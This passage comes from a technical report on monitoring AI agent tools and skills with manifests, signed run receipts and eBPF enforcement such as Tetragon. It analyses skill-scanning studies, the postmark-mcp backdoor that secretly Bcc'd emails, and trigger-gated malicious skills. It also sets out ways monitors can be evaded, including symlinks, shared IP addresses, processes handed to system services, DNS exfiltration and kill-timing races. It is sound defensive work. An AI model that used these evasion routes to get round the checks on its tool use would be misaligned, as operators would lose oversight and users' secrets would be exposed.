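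| 6 | Wrote `notes.md` | `/home/ana/project/notes.md` | Covered |

The comparison finds events 3 and 5. It finds no unused permissions, because the tool used all four entries. An entry that stays unused over many runs is a candidate for removal. Checking for unused entries could have revealed the unnecessary file permission that one developer pointed out to Bühler and colleagues.

If the comparison finds no violations but the receipt shows that the observer lost events or wasn't monitoring files, the report should mark the result as incomplete.

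Tool authors could use the same comparison before publishing. grith suggests that a release could fail its automated tests if the tool's behaviour goes beyond the manifest and nobody has reviewed the change.

### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path. If the repository contains a link from `old-notes.txt` to `~/.aws/credentials`, the tool can read the credentials by opening the link, and the recorded path will appear to be inside the repository. The tool could create the link itself, or an attacker could have placed it there earlier.

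Resolving the link after the run isn't reliable, because the tool may have deleted or changed it by then. The observer has to record which file the kernel opened, for example with a Linux Security Modules hook that runs after the kernel has followed the link. Simplifying a path as text, without following its links, is also unsafe. If `docs` is a link to another folder, `docs/../keys.txt` refers to a file beside that folder, not one in the repository.

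A hard link is more difficult to detect because it is a second name for the same file, with no target to follow. The observer can detect one by recording the file's inode number and disk, then comparing both with those of files known to hold secrets.

### Shared addresses

Many websites can share one IP address, especially if they use the same hosting company. If an attacker's site shares 198.51.100.20 with `api.example.com`, connections to the two sites look the same in the `connect` record. The tool could look up the permitted name, connect to that address and then request the attacker's site. AgentBox's firewall would allow this too.

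The observer can get more evidence from the start of an encrypted connection, which usually includes the name of the requested site. But the tool sets that name, and some servers may accept a different one in the encrypted request that follows. Hooks on the TLS library can reveal that request if the tool uses a library the observer recognises. Without such evidence, the report should mark the address as matching and the site as unconfirmed. An operator who needs certainty can send the tool's traffic through a proxy that checks the site and makes the connection itself.

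### Child processes

The manifest permits `git`, but it shouldn't permit everything `git` can do. `git diff --no-index` can display files outside a repository, and `git push` can send data to another server. Under grith's rule, programs started by a tool have the same limits as the tool. If `git` reads the credentials file on behalf of release-notes, the comparison should report it just as it reports event 3.

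This works only while the observer can connect the child process to the tool. grith lists several ways to pass work to a program outside the process tree, including Docker and `systemd-run`, which starts a program through a Linux system service. The program's file reads then appear to come from that service. Contacting such a service should therefore require a separate manifest entry, and the comparison should report any contact without one.

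### A background list that hides misuse

Without a background list, every run would produce many false alarms, and people would soon ignore the reports. But each entry on the list is an exception that a malicious tool can use. If the list accepts anything `git` reads, a tool can use `git` to steal the credentials file without being reported. If it accepts every name lookup, a tool can send out stolen data by putting it in the names it looks up under a domain the attacker controls. Bhardwaj's benchmark includes this method.

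grith's own product shows how such exceptions arise. Its standard settings for Claude and Codex trust the folders where those agents keep their files, so that they can work normally. Skills may be stored in the same folders, and grith acknowledges that its software lets programs read and change those skill files without a decision specific to the skill. It warns that restrictions on a skill must apply before any such list of trusted paths.

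Background entries should therefore be as specific as the manifest. In the release-notes example, the list would allow `git` to read `/home/ana/.gitconfig` and nothing else in the home directory, and would accept lookups only for names in the manifest. An operator can start the list by recording the events from a tool that does nothing, then review each addition by hand. The list should never include files known to hold secrets. The report should give the list's hash and the number of events it removed, so another reader can repeat the comparison with a stricter list.

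## A scan of 6,309 agent skills: how often declarations match behaviour

Checking a run against a manifest requires a manifest, and for most agent skills the nearest thing to one is the optional `allowed-tools` field. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared this field with the contents of published skills. About seven in eight skills listed no tools, and most of the lists in the others left out something the skill could do.

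### What `allowed-tools` permits

The Agent Skills *Specification* defines the field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". Its example, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, pre-approves shell commands that use `git` or `jq`, along with the agent's file-reading tool.

A coding agent often asks the user before it runs a command or edits a file. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking while the skill is active. Despite its name, the field doesn't block any tools, and the agent can still call unlisted ones under the user's ordinary permission settings. To stop a skill from using a tool, the user has to add a rule to those settings. The documentation also warns that a skill can use the field to give itself broad access.

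Organisations can use one of Anthropic's settings to make Claude Code ignore these grants in skills that it downloads from a user's online account.

A skill that uses an unlisted tool therefore breaks no rule. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) call such use a "declaration mismatch" and say it isn't in itself an unauthorised operation.

Suppose the author of release-notes published it as a skill with `allowed-tools: Read Write Bash(git:*)`. The list includes neither network connection. Because `Read` has no path attached, the agent could open the cloud keys without asking. The author could mention network access in another optional field, `compatibility`, but that field holds up to 500 characters of free text, which software can't reliably match with recorded events.

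### How Pandey and colleagues examined the skills

The sample consists of 3,947 listings from the skillsmp marketplace and 2,362 from the ClawHub marketplace, all scanned between 28 July and 25 August 2026. Pandey and colleagues took them from the middle of the popularity range, leaving out the most popular skills, which other people already examine, and those that nobody uses. The figures therefore describe this sample rather than either marketplace as a whole.

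A language model first read every file in each skill's folder and listed the capabilities it found evidence for. An agent then ran all but three of the 6,309 skills once each in a sandbox, which recorded processes, tool calls and network traffic. Finally, a model from a different company judged the recorded traces of 5,769 skills. Pandey and colleagues chose skills for the sandbox without first checking whether they looked suspicious, so the results also cover harmless ones.

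The first model found evidence that about half the skills could run shell commands and 35% could read files. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the study counts as elevated. Far fewer, 338 skills or 5.4%, were rated malicious or suspicious. A marketplace that warned about every skill with an elevated capability would flag most of its catalogue. Pandey and colleagues suggest reviewing risky combinations instead. For example, 397 skills could both read credentials and send data over the network, as release-notes does, which is few enough for people to review by hand.

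### Understated and overstated declarations

Of the 6,061 skills whose settings at the top of `SKILL.md` could be parsed by software, 770 (12.7%) listed at least one tool under `allowed-tools`. Pandey and colleagues compared each list with the capabilities the first model had inferred, using five classes that both could express. They left out credentials and environment variables because `allowed-tools` cannot express them, so every skill that used them would have seemed to understate its needs.

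| Result of the comparison | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| List and capabilities matched | 166 | 22% |
| List omitted a capability | 300 | 39% |
| List included an unneeded capability | 147 | 19% |
| Both errors, in different classes | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 lists (59%) understated what the skill could do and 304 (39%) overstated it. Authors most often left out shell commands and network connections, and most often listed file reading that the skill didn't need.

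The omissions are not necessarily errors. Listing a tool in the field only stops the agent from asking the user to approve its use, so an author who wants the user to approve each shell command is right to leave the shell out. Authors may also have had no suitable tool to list. If a skill's Python script contacts a server, the agent runs the script through the shell and uses no separate network tool.

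Skills declare tools they don't need less often than they omit tools they use, but overdeclaring has a more direct effect because the agent stops asking about the unneeded tools. When a skill omits a tool, the agent still asks about it.

Authors on ClawHub filled in the field for 17.7% of skills, compared with 9.9% on skillsmp. But 88% of the ClawHub lists understated the skill's capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Persuading more authors to fill in the field might not be enough alone to get a marketplace more accurate information.

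All these figures compare the author's list with a model's assessment of what the skill could do. The sandbox runs allow a comparison with observed behaviour, which is closer to checking a receipt. In those runs, 91 of the 770 skills used at least one of the five classes, and 54 of the 91 used a class the author hadn't listed.

The 54 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the agent running a skill also produces events. Pandey and colleagues added a control run for a smaller group of skills. Shell commands and reads of environment variables appeared in every control run, so neither could be attributed to the skill. Pandey and colleagues don't say which classes the 54 skills used. If many of the cases involved the shell, the agent may have been responsible for those events.

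### Why Android apps showed the opposite error

Earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills found that developers usually request more access than they need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Android refuses an action if the app never requested the permission for it, so a developer who forgets a permission sees the app fail during testing and adds it. Requesting too many permissions causes no failure, so the unnecessary requests tend to remain.

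With `allowed-tools`, a missing entry causes at most an extra question, so authors have little reason to notice it.

If this explanation is right, authors would soon add the missing entries once agents started enforcing manifests, as AgentBound does for MCP servers. Some would probably request broad access to avoid further failures. Comparing runs with manifests would then reveal fewer violations and more unused permissions. Nobody has tested this on skills, because the current format has no permissions to enforce.

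### How much weight the figures can bear

The 12.7% figure is the most reliable because it requires only parsing public files, whereas the 59% figure depends on a model's judgement of what each skill can do.

That judgement can vary between scans. When Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 skills again, the verdict on whether a skill was malicious stayed the same for 84% of them. Most of the changes were in skills close to the threshold. They don't report how often the capability labels stayed the same, and the declaration results depend on those labels. Their manual check also concerned malice. They read 140 skills rated harmless and found no missed threats, which puts the rate of missed threats among such skills below about 2.1% with 95% confidence.

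The paper discloses that the scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where three of the paper's five authors work, and that no outside party has evaluated it. The prompts and scoring rules are proprietary, and the scan reports aren't public. Researchers can request selected tables and an anonymous list of exposure scores, but they couldn't use these to recalculate the count of 457 understated lists.

The skills are also not independent. One publisher accounts for 266 of them, so its habits can noticeably affect a percentage.

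### What a sandbox run misses

The next table compares what the first model inferred from the files with the tool calls recorded in the sandbox.

| Capability | Inferred from the files | Recorded in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Run shell commands | About 50% | 518 skills (8%) |
| Connect to the network | 31% | 286 skills (5%) |
| Read credentials | 13% | 344 skills (5%) |
| Write files | 31% | 2,571 skills (41%) |

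About half the skills could reach a shell, but the sandbox recorded only about one in twelve using it. A single run follows only a few of the paths through a skill. For example, if a skill uploads a report only when the user asks, a test without that request won't record a connection. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that writes permanent settings for the agent. No other file mentions the script, so the sandbox never ran it.

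For these reasons, they treat the sandbox results as a lower bound on what a skill can do. That holds for events the skill caused, but clearly not for file writing, where the sandbox figure is higher than the inferred one, presumably because the agent saved its own output.

The shell figure of 518 skills is uncertain for other reasons. The process records show language runtimes, the programs that run languages such as Python, for 1,448 skills, so the number of skills that led to a program starting may be well above 518. Environment reads also appeared for exactly 518 skills, and a different model did the initial reading for exactly 518. Pandey and colleagues don't discuss the match, which could be a coincidence, or the recorder may have logged shell events and environment reads for only one batch.

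Reading the skills' files and running the skills found different problems. Of the 3,339 skills that at least one method flagged as risky, both flagged only 978. Running the skills flagged 708 that reading the files had missed.

Testing skills one at a time also misses harm that requires two skills together. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that copies cloud keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from the same folder. Each has a legitimate purpose, but a malicious web page could get an agent to run one after the other and leak the keys. Each skill's receipt would show only half of the leak.

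### Searching for malicious skills and vulnerable servers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, used sandbox runs to find malicious skills. They collected 98,380 skills and narrowed them to 4,287 by searching for suspicious patterns. They ran each one three to five times in a container holding fake keys, with a limit of 60 seconds. Of the 762 that triggered a warning, two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious.

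Because Liu and colleagues ran only skills that already looked suspicious, their results can't show how often an ordinary skill does something undeclared. One publisher was also responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, so the percentages partly reflect that publisher's template.

The study helps identify which mismatches matter. Of the 157 malicious skills, 115 did something that their public description did not indicate, most often contacting an undocumented network address. Most of the lists that Pandey and colleagues checked also omitted a capability, but few skills in their sample seemed malicious. An unlisted tool is therefore poor evidence of malice, but a connection to an undocumented address deserves a closer look, which is another reason for a manifest to name hosts.

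The 157 confirmed cases are a minimum. Liu and colleagues examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed, and concluded that 93.2% of them contained malicious code that would run only when triggered. If the same share held for all 4,130, about 3,850 more skills would be malicious, roughly 25 times the confirmed number. The estimate depends on two researchers' reading of code that never did anything harmful in the sandbox, so it needs independent confirmation.

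*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that searches an MCP server's code and tool descriptions for risky patterns. It can also run the server in a container, send it hostile inputs and record the result with eBPF. In tests on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the pattern search found capabilities in only two because it doesn't yet support JavaScript, while the container runs found capabilities in all nine.

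The nine-out-of-nine result is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues report no container runs on harmless servers. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, even though their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have recorded mainly what any JavaScript server does in that container.

Tests with hostile inputs can reach code that an ordinary request wouldn't. But if such an input makes a server read a password file, the record shows what an attacker could make the server do rather than what it does for its users. Receipts from these tests should therefore be labelled and kept separate from those of ordinary runs.

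### How many receipts it takes to see a rare action

Receipts from ordinary use could cover far more situations than a sandbox. Many people would run the same tool on different files, with different requests, over months. None of these studies collected such receipts, but the benefit is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. If an action occurs in a share `p` of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of `n` receipts records it is:

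```
P(recorded at least once) = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

Suppose release-notes reads the cloud keys in 1% of runs. The chance that none of 100 runs reads them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of recording at least one read is about 63%.

| Receipts | Action in 10% of runs | Action in 1% of runs | Action in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
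| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Liu and colleagues ran each skill at most five times, which would usually miss an action that occurs once in a hundred runs. As a rule of thumb, the number of receipts needed for a 95% chance of recording an action is about three divided by the action's rate, so an action that occurs once in a thousand runs needs about 3,000 receipts.

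The calculation assumes that every receipt comes from the same code and that the observer would have recorded the action. The first assumption often fails for skills. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that depend on other software, and 2,830 of these did not fix the version of at least one dependency. Two users with identical copies of a skill may therefore run different code. The hash in the receipt should cover the installed dependencies as well as the skill's own files.

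The lack of independence between runs is the more serious problem, because an attacker can choose when the tool misbehaves. Liu and colleagues describe a skill called Stealth Ops, which downloads its harmful part only under conditions such as administrator rights, a production server's name or a time outside office hours. On a machine that never meets these conditions, repeated runs will not reveal the harmful behaviour.

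Suppose release-notes steals keys only at one company, which employs 1% of the skill's users. With one receipt from each of 300 randomly chosen users, the chance of recording the theft is still 95%. If the 300 receipts come from only ten users, thirty each, the chance falls to about 10%, because the skill behaves the same way in every run on a given machine. The chance is zero if the company keeps its receipts private, as a company with valuable secrets may well do.

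A date-based trigger has a similar effect. If a tool starts stealing keys in December, even ten thousand receipts from November will show no theft.

Tool authors could also add clean receipts from their own machines, with valid signatures and events that might be accurate. Anyone who pools receipts should therefore count independent operators, code versions and dates as well as runs. Even then, 300 clean receipts from 300 operators would show only that the action is probably rare on machines like theirs.

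## The postmark-mcp email server: harm that stays within the manifest

Even thousands of receipts won't expose a harmful action that produces the same events as a permitted one. In September 2025, postmark-mcp, an email tool for AI agents, began sending hidden copies of its users' messages to an outside address. It sent them through the email service it was supposed to use, so it needed no unusual files or connections.

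### What happened in September 2025

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. It had an official MCP server on GitHub, but Postmark says it had not published this server on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, before the incident. Someone using the npm account `phanpak` copied the code and published it there as `postmark-mcp`. The first versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added a line that put `phan@giftshop.club` in the Bcc field of outgoing messages, so it received copies without the other recipients knowing.

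The security company Koi, which discovered the change, warns that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but this one turned malicious in about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and the last release, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) also dates 1.0.16 to 17 September. The publisher had deleted the package from npm by 25 September, but installed copies kept working.

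Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18 but relied on others' reports for which version introduced the backdoor. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also gives 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

The number of victims is much less certain. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total and Koi reports 1,500 a week. These figures are compatible because the package was available for only about ten days. Neither figure shows how many people were affected, because some people downloaded only harmless versions, and download counts generally include automated systems and repeat installations.

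Koi presents its figure of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day as a guess. It assumes that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Neither Koi nor Postmark gives a number of confirmed victims.

Koi also says the tool copied every email. But in the code that Snyk published, only the `sendEmail` function adds the hidden recipient, not the second function, which sends messages based on saved templates.

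### The manifest of an honest version

The published code is short enough to show what an honest version would need. The server reads its settings from environment variables and a file called `.env`. One of these settings is the token that lets it send email through the user's Postmark account. It starts no other programs and writes no files. In the format used earlier for release-notes, its manifest could be:

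```yaml
requested-permissions:
  filesystem:
    read:
      - '${package}/**'
      - '${workspace}/.env'
    write: []
  process:
    spawn: []
  network:
    connect:
      - 'api.postmarkapp.com:443'
  secrets:
    use:
      - 'POSTMARK_SERVER_TOKEN'
```

`${package}` is the folder that holds the installed code and its dependencies, and `${workspace}` is the folder where the server starts.

The manifest above leaves out attachment downloads. An agent can give `sendEmail` a list of web addresses for attachments, and the server will download them from any host. Even a harmless version of the server would therefore cause a violation if it downloaded one from a host the manifest doesn't list. To permit these downloads, the manifest's author would have to allow connections to any host, and a malicious version could then upload data straight to an attacker.

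### The receipt for a stolen email

Suppose Ana's agent uses the tool to send an invoice to `customer@example.com`. The table compares what an observer would record for the last harmless version and the first harmful one, leaving out background events.

| Receipt entry | Version 1.0.15 | Version 1.0.16 | Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | Its own code, `.env` | Its own code, `.env` | Covered |
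| Files written | None | None | – |
| Programs started | None | None | – |
| Connections | `api.postmarkapp.com:443` | `api.postmarkapp.com:443` | Covered |
| Hash of the tool's code | First hash | Different hash | Not part of the comparison |

The comparison finds no violations in either version. The receipt for 1.0.16 is accurate, its signature verifies, and a witness would confirm that nobody had removed a record.

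Postmark's *Email API* puts Bcc in the same request as the recipient, subject and text, so Ana's computer sends one request and Postmark's servers deliver both the email and the attacker's copy. Blocking `giftshop.club` on the user's own network, as Snyk advised, therefore wouldn't have stopped the copying. Recording the size of each request would hardly help either, because the extra field adds only 27 bytes and emails vary in length by far more.

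A call receipt would also show nothing wrong. The server returns a confirmation to the agent that it sent the email, with a message number, the subject and the address the agent asked for. Postmark's documented response to the server doesn't list Bcc recipients either.

Only the hash differs. If Ana's policy allowed only the hash of 1.0.15, she would have had to approve the update, and a careful reviewer could have found the new line. But the version numbers suggest up to 19 releases in three days, so she would soon have been approving updates out of habit. Anyone who first installed the tool after the change would have had no earlier hash to compare with it.

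The hash becomes more useful after someone discovers the backdoor, because Ana can then find every affected run by searching her receipts for that hash. Searching by version number could mislead her, because the package file Snyk published for 1.0.18 gives the version as 1.0.14, and the server reports version 1.0.0 to clients.

### Limiting the recipients

A manifest could say who may receive email as well as which host the tool may contact. For an agent that writes only to Ana's colleagues, the extra entry might be:

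```yaml
  email:
    recipients:
      - '*@example.com'
```

This entry doesn't cover `phan@giftshop.club`, so the comparison would report a violation on the first copied email. This kind of entry works less well for an agent that writes to new customers every day, because the author can't list them in advance, and an entry that allows any recipient also allows the attacker.

Ana could instead forbid hidden copies. That rule would have caught this backdoor, but some companies use Bcc to archive their mail, and the current official server accepts a `bcc` argument. An attacker could also get around the rule by sending a separate email.

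To check the rule, the observer has to read the To, Cc and Bcc fields of each outgoing request, but the tool encrypts the request before sending it. A hook on the TLS library could recover the fields. A proxy that decrypts the request could also block the message before it reaches Postmark. The operator can set this up as policy without the tool author's help, which matters because a malicious author would declare a broad list of allowed recipients.

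Postmark could enforce the rule more simply, but its tokens don't support it. According to Postmark, a token allows every operation on its part of the account. The official server has an optional allowlist, but only for webhooks, the web addresses where Postmark sends notices about opened, clicked or undelivered messages. The server itself applies that list, so a malicious copy could ignore it.

Postmark already requires all recipients to share the sender's domain while an account awaits approval, according to its list of error codes. Offering a similar limit to established customers therefore seems feasible. On an account awaiting approval, version 1.0.16 would presumably have failed whenever it tried to add the hidden recipient, and the sudden failures might have led someone to look at the code.

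### Comparing the agent's request with the outgoing message

A list of permitted recipients isn't needed if the observer knows whom the agent asked the tool to write to. The call receipt can supply the arguments, and a TLS hook or proxy can supply the message that left the computer. For Ana's invoice, using the published code, the two compare as follows:

| Field sent to Postmark | Value | Where it came from |
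|---|---|---|
| `To` | `customer@example.com` | The agent's `to` argument |
| `Subject`, `TextBody` | The invoice | The agent's arguments |
| `From`, `ReplyTo` | Ana's usual address | Ana's settings |
| `MessageStream` | `outbound` | Ana's settings |
| `TrackOpens`, `TrackLinks` | Tracking switched on | Fixed in the code |
| `Bcc` | `phan@giftshop.club` | Fixed in the code |

A rule that flagged every field the agent didn't request would raise an alarm for each honest email, because the sender and tracking options don't come from the agent either. A more useful rule covers only recipients:

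```
unrequested = recipients in the outgoing message
              - recipients in the agent's call
              - recipients in the operator's settings
```

For the invoice, this leaves `phan@giftshop.club`. The comparison would have exposed the backdoor on the first email, even for an agent allowed to email anyone. It would also need to flag any message with no matching call, since the tool could send one without being called.

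This approach needs only the operator's cooperation, but someone must write a translation between the tool's arguments and each service's request format. Postmark accepts up to 50 recipients per message and 500 messages per batch, and the software has to read all of them correctly. The tool's author shouldn't write the translation, because a malicious author could list the hidden recipient as a normal setting.

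The observer also has to handle private text, although it can discard everything except the addresses after the comparison. Comparing the contents too is difficult for attachments and templates. An attachment arrives as a web address and leaves as an encoded file. With a template, the agent supplies only a template number and some values, and Postmark assembles the message on its own computers.

A malicious tool could avoid the hook by using its own encryption code. The observer would then record a connection to Postmark but couldn't read the request, and the report should mark that run as incomplete. A proxy is harder to avoid if a firewall blocks every other route.

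The comparison can't detect a misled agent. If a web page leads Ana's agent to request a hidden copy, the official server will pass that request on. The arguments and the message then match, even though Ana didn't want the copy.

### A record signed by the email service

Postmark must receive the hidden recipient's address to deliver the copy. According to Postmark's documentation, its stored record of each message lists To, Cc and Bcc recipients separately. Koi and Snyk rely on such records when they advise users to search their email logs for `giftshop.club`.

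Ana could therefore have found the theft without any new technology, if she had known to look. She should get the records directly from Postmark. The official server can now search sent messages, but a malicious copy could leave out the results that expose it.

A receipt signed by the receiving service, as in the protocol by Figuera, would turn this record into evidence for other people. The basic receipt contains only hashes of the service's input and output, so it wouldn't reveal the address. To check the input hash, Ana would have to reconstruct exactly what an honest server would have sent, and a mismatch would show only that something differed. The output hash wouldn't help, since Postmark's response omits Bcc recipients. But the format lets a service add its own fields, so Postmark could include the full list of recipients, encrypted for Ana.

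The signature adds little to Ana's own investigation, because she reads the log directly from Postmark. It matters more to a customer whose invoice leaked, because Ana could edit an exported log before sharing it. But Postmark would first have to adopt the protocol.

Postmark says its official server now identifies itself and the connecting client in every request, which helps an operator tell its messages from those of other software. A malicious copy could send the same identifying details, so they don't prove which code sent a message.

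A list of recipients also doesn't show which of them Ana wanted. If she never uses Bcc, a single Bcc address is suspicious. But if she uses Bcc to archive her mail, someone has to compare the list with her settings and the agent's requests.

### Access to a resource and permission to use it

A stricter comparison of the same events wouldn't have solved the problem, and neither would better signatures or more receipts. Versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 have the same manifest and produce the same events, so any method that uses only the manifest and events must give both versions the same verdict. It would either flag every honest email or accept every stolen one. The hash in the receipt shows that the code changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

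Receipts that list files, hosts and programs show which resources a tool accessed, but not whether it was allowed to use them that way. That depends on the contents of the request and on what the user wanted. The problem is greatest for services that hold or deliver data for many people, such as email, file storage and code hosting, because a tool can contact the permitted host and still give the data to the wrong person. The email skill in the SkillGuard tests, which attackers told to forward a whole inbox, had the same weakness.

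The release-notes tool could use this method too. If anyone can open an account at `api.example.com`, the thief could receive the cloud keys there, and the receipt would no longer show a connection to 203.0.113.7. The comparison would still report the read of `~/.aws/credentials`, because the tool had no permission to open that file. With `postmark-mcp`, both reading the data and sending it out were permitted, because the tool needed the text of each email and needed Postmark to send it.

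## Tetragon: stopping an execution that breaks policy

Enforcing a manifest wouldn't have stopped `postmark-mcp`, but it could stop release-notes, which does break its manifest. An operator who only reads the receipt after the run finds out too late to protect the cloud keys. Tetragon, the open-source eBPF monitor from in-toto's container-build example, can respond while a tool is running by recording the violation, refusing the operation or killing the process.

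### A policy for the cloud keys

A Tetragon policy names a kernel function, sets conditions on its arguments and gives an action to take when they match. The core of a policy for release-notes on Ana's computer, adapted from examples in Tetragon's documentation, could be:

```yaml
kprobes:
- call: "security_file_permission"
  syscall: false
  args:
  - index: 0
    type: "file"
  - index: 1
    type: "int"
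  selectors:
  - matchBinaries:
    - operator: "In"
      values:
      - "/opt/release-notes/server"
      followChildren: true
    matchArgs:
    - index: 0
      operator: "Equal"
      values:
      - "/home/ana/.aws/credentials"
    - index: 1
      operator: "Equal"
      values:
      - "4"
    matchActions:
    - action: Sigkill
```

The kernel calls `security_file_permission` to check access when a program reads or writes an open file. The first argument is the file and the second is the kind of access, where 4 means reading. `matchBinaries` limits the policy to the tool's program. Without that limit, the policy would also kill Amazon's command-line software whenever it read the keys. `followChildren` extends the policy to programs the tool starts, such as `git`.

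On a match, the eBPF program in the kernel sends SIGKILL, a signal that ends a process and that the process can't ignore. If Ana removes the last two lines, Tetragon only records the read, and the tool gets the keys. She can also replace the action with a refusal:

```yaml
    matchActions:
    - action: Override
      argError: -1
```

The read then fails with the error "operation not permitted". The tool keeps running, so Ana probably still gets her release notes.

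This policy misses files that a program reads by mapping them into memory, and catching those reads needs a second hook. Many MCP servers are scripts, so the program the kernel runs is an interpreter such as Node.js or Python, and a rule for the interpreter would apply to every other script it runs. Giving each tool its own container helps, because Tetragon can select containers by name on Kubernetes, a system for managing them. The operator should also load the policy before starting the tool, since `followChildren` misses child processes that already exist.

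*Detecting Compromised CI with eBPF and Cilium Tetragon* (Rice, 2026) demonstrates a policy for network connections in an automated build job. A script used `curl` to send a fake secret to `example.com`. The policy matched calls to the kernel function `tcp_connect` by any program named `curl`, and the log shows a connection attempt, after which SIGKILL terminated `curl`. The policy would not have stopped the same upload from a Python script or over a protocol other than TCP. Rice presents the policies only as examples.

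### Why a kill can come too late

Tetragon's *Enforcement* warns that SIGKILL doesn't always stop the operation that triggered it, so data may still reach a file after the kernel has sent the signal. Haesbaert explains the delay in *Signaling from within*. A process in the middle of a system call may hold locks and other kernel resources, so the kernel can't simply remove it. The kernel marks the signal as pending, and the process dies just before control would return to the program. In one test, an eBPF program killed `touch` as it opened a file that didn't exist yet. The process died, but the empty file was on the disk.

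Haesbaert ran similar tests for other operations on four Linux file systems.

| Operation | Result when the process was killed |
|---|---|
| Rename, delete, truncate or link a file, or change its permissions | Took effect on all four |
| Write to a file | Took effect on Btrfs, stopped on ext4, XFS and tmpfs |
| Write to a pipe | Took effect |
| Start a new process | Stopped |

Writing differs between filesystems because ext4, XFS and tmpfs check for a pending fatal signal before they begin a write, and Btrfs doesn't. These results come from two kernel versions, and other versions may behave differently.

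The finding about pipes matters for local MCP servers because they usually exchange messages with clients through pipes. If an operator's rule kills a server for sending a suspicious result, the agent may still receive that result.

Killing the process works better against reads. The read may finish, but the program never runs again, so it can't use the data. `sendfile`, a system call that copies a file straight to a network connection, is one exception, because the kernel might send the keys before the process dies.

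Refusing the operation avoids this problem. Linux Security Modules hooks run before the operation proceeds, so the kernel abandons it if an eBPF program returns an error there.

Tetragon's `Override` can make system calls and security checks fail, but not most other kernel functions. According to Tetragon's documentation, it needs a particular kernel build option, and overriding security checks needs Linux 5.7 or later. To stop both the operation and the process, an operator can combine `Override` with a signal.

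### A decision after 10 or 200 milliseconds

A rule inside the kernel can act before the system call returns, but the rule has to be simple. The full comparison with a manifest runs in an ordinary program outside the kernel, and the tool keeps running in the meantime.

The next table uses invented times to show the effect. Release-notes reads the cloud keys at 0 milliseconds, connects to the unknown address at 40 milliseconds and finishes sending the keys at 60 milliseconds. The "Refuse" column assumes the kernel has one rule for the keys and another for connections.

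| Time | What the tool tries to do | Refuse in the kernel | Kill after 10 ms | Kill after 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Read the cloud keys | Refused | Done | Done |
| 20 ms | Connect to `api.example.com` | Done | Prevented | Done |
| 40 ms | Connect to `203.0.113.7` | Refused | Prevented | Done |
| 60 ms | Finish sending the keys | Prevented | Prevented | Done |
| 190–210 ms | Write `notes.md` | Done | Prevented | Half done |

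The slower kill is the worst outcome for Ana, who loses both her keys and her notes. A kill prevents the theft only if:

```
time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the keys leave
```

The operator can measure and reduce the left side, but the attacker controls the right side. A tool could open the connection first, then read the keys and send them within a millisecond. Even if opening the connection triggered an alert, a decision 10 milliseconds later would be too late. Files that hold secrets therefore need a rule in the kernel, and slower decisions are better suited to limiting further damage.

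### What a safe kill needs

An operator who relies on killing tools needs:

1. a decision that comes before the harm
2. a way to find every process in the run
3. a way to revoke credentials the tool has already read
4. a record of the effects the tool completed
5. a final receipt from a component that survives the kill
6. a rule for when the observer fails

Rice's second demonstration shows why killing one process may not be enough. A script ran `head` to read `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds password hashes, and Tetragon killed `head`. The script then stopped with exit code 137, the code a shell reports when SIGKILL ends a command. It stopped only because its author had told the shell to quit at the first error. A malicious script would leave out that setting and try something else.

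Datadog, which sells monitoring software, lets a rule kill a single process, a container or a cgroup (a set of processes that the kernel manages together). Killing the cgroup also ends any of the tool's children that are still in it. The cgroup must not include the agent, or killing it will end the user's whole session. Keeping the agent out is hard when a skill's scripts run through the agent's own shell. A tool can also hand work to a system service outside the cgroup, and that work will continue after the kill.

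Killing the tool doesn't recall a key it has already sent. After the 200-millisecond decision, Ana has to revoke the key, issue a new one and check her cloud account for activity she doesn't recognise. After the 10-millisecond decision, the keys may never have left the machine, but the tool could have passed them to another process or saved them in a file. Unless the receipt rules that out, she should revoke them, even though this will interrupt other programs that use them. If the kernel refuses the read, she doesn't need to revoke anything, which is the main advantage of refusing the read over killing the tool.

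A kill can also damage legitimate work. It may leave `notes.md` half written. If it ends `git` while `git` holds a lock file, some `git` commands may fail until someone deletes that file. A tool can protect its output by writing to a temporary file and renaming it when complete. Effects on other computers are harder to reverse. If Tetragon kills a tool just after it sends an email, running the tool again may send a second copy, so the operator needs to know which steps finished.

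The operator can send SIGTERM instead, which asks a program to exit and gives it time to clean up. This suits a faulty tool, but a malicious one can ignore the signal or use the time to finish the theft.

### The receipt for a killed run

A tool that has been killed can't write the last entry of its own receipt, and the agent may have terminated with it. The observer has to write that entry, so it must run outside the group of processes that the operator kills.

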